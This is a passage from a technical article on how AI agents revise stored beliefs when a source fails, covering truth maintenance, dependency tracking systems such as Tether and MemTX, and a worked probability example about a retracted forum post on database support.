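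Let *F* be the assumption that the forum post is sound, *N* that the release note is sound, and *D* that the project still uses the database. Treating either document as sufficient evidence, the system would store:

| Belief | Sets of assumptions that support it |
|---|---|
| The library has dropped support | {*F*} or {*N*} |
| The project should stay on the old version | {*F*, *D*} or {*N*, *D*} |

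If the forum post fails, the system deletes every set that contains *F*. Both beliefs still have a set left, so the system keeps both. Without the release note, neither would have any support, and the system would withdraw both.

An agent must not keep two beliefs just because each supports the other. A summary written back to memory may cite the original note, and a later revision of the note may cite the summary. If the forum post behind them fails, each still appears to have support from the other. To prevent this, *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) proposes that a belief that depended on a failed premise can return only if the agent derives it again from evidence that does not depend on that premise, even indirectly.

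A shared topic does not establish that one belief depends on another. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), a later conversation about trains does not invalidate a travel itinerary, but a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation for the old destination. The system first looks broadly for memories that new evidence might affect, then checks whether each one conflicts with that evidence.

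### Tests of dependency tracking

An agent has difficulty withdrawing the right beliefs when it is told what failed but not which beliefs depended on it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, tested agents that decide whether items such as software packages are safe to publish. A library might pass a check because the key used to sign one of its components is valid. Weeks later, a notice announces that the key is no longer valid but doesn't mention the library. An agent whose memory stored separate facts still published 62% of the items that had failed in this indirect way, though each record was true when the agent wrote it.

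The Tether system links each conclusion to the exact versions of the items it depends on. Before the agent reads a conclusion, a program follows these links through the whole memory and marks the conclusion as unsettled if anything it depends on, directly or indirectly, has failed or has a newer version. Agents with Tether published only 0.3% of the indirectly failing items and ran 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. Discarding every earlier conclusion after any failure was just as safe but required 32% more checks than Tether.

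Tether did worse when the agent learned of a dependency in a different session from the one in which it reached the conclusion. The share of indirectly failing items it published rose to 9.4% when the agent learned of the dependency before reaching the conclusion, and to 22.1% when it learned of it afterwards. Missing links caused nearly all of these errors. Agents published 1 of 370 failing items when the chain of links was complete, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. If the coding agent later discovers that a blogger copied the forum post, it should add that link to its earlier note.

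A claim may also be worth keeping after one of its sources fails. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair method that keeps a conclusion if it has support that does not depend on the faulty memory. In 150 test cases, the method corrected the agent's answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% when a language model planned the repair. Removing the check for independent support raised the correction rate slightly, to 88.0%, but reduced the share of sound memories kept from 100% to 98.6%. The check is lenient because one unaffected source is enough, even if it supports only part of the conclusion. When the agent used the repaired memory again, the error returned in 26.6% of the corrected cases, compared with 12.1% for the language model's repairs, which redid more of the work.

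Checking only whether an update agrees with nearby records can spread an error. Suppose the memory wrongly says that support is gone, but also contains a correct instruction to upgrade. Changing the instruction to "do not upgrade" would make the two records consistent and both of them wrong. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, compared ways to prevent this using 130 updates that a DeepSeek model had proposed:

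| Rule for accepting an update | Updates that introduced a new error |
|---|---|
| Accept everything | 13 |
| Accept changes that agree with the records they directly depend on | 5 |
| Also require everything further up the chain to be valid | 0 |

The strictest rule also blocked some correct changes when tested with another model, because the agent could not confirm the records they depended on. That model's updates introduced no new errors under any rule. The tests used a complete list of dependencies and exact rules for checking them, which an agent working from web pages rarely has.

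An agent that withdraws a belief should keep a record of it. Wang and colleagues compared PACMI, a system that tracks which memories depend on outdated ones, with a method that overwrote old memories. PACMI answered all the questions about the past correctly, while the overwriting method answered 42% correctly. Turning off the step that carries a change through to dependent memories raised PACMI's errors from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference that could be due to chance. Each memory was so small that the new evidence usually reached the model even without that step.

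### If the forum post is retracted

Suppose the forum poster withdraws the post and explains that they mistyped a password. The error is no longer evidence about the library, so the agent should divide the claim's odds by the factor of 2.33 that the post contributed. The three blog posts are still online but add no evidence.

The forum post and the release note together had raised the odds to 21, a probability of 0.955. Removing the post leaves odds of 9, a probability of 0.90. A truth maintenance system would keep the claim because the release note still supports it, but 0.90 is below the earlier example's threshold of about 0.944 for storing a claim as fact. The agent should therefore make the claim provisional again and test the connection before relying on it.

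Without the release note, the agent removes the post, which returns the odds to 1 and the probability to its starting value of 0.50. The agent should then withdraw the claim. If it had counted the three blog posts as independent evidence, it would still put the probability at 0.927, even though the claim's only origin had failed.

The poster might also say that the new version connects with the right password, which would be a new report against the claim. If that report is 70% reliable, it multiplies the odds by 0.43 and lowers the probability to 0.79 with the release note and 0.30 without it.

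The agent then has to deal with everything it derived from the claim. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, treat different kinds of record differently. Their system revokes beliefs, sets summaries aside so that it can rebuild them from the remaining sources, and reverses actions where possible. Applied to the database, a similar approach would give:

| Record | With the release note | Without the release note |
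|---|---|---|
| The claim that support is gone | Make provisional, at 0.90 | Withdraw |
| Notes on the three blog posts | Keep as history, with no weight | Keep as history, with no weight |
| A summary saying the database prevents an upgrade | Rewrite using the release note | Set aside |
| A setting that keeps the project on the old version | Keep until the agent tests the connection | Remove, unless the project needs it for another reason |

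Li and colleagues note that such a repair applies only to records whose origins the system has stored. If the agent wrote a summary without linking it to the forum post, the summary would remain after the retraction and could later look like independent support for the claim.

The agent should also keep a record of the retraction and the reason for it. Otherwise, in a later session, it might find one of the blog posts, fail to find the deleted forum post, and store the same claim again as if it were new.
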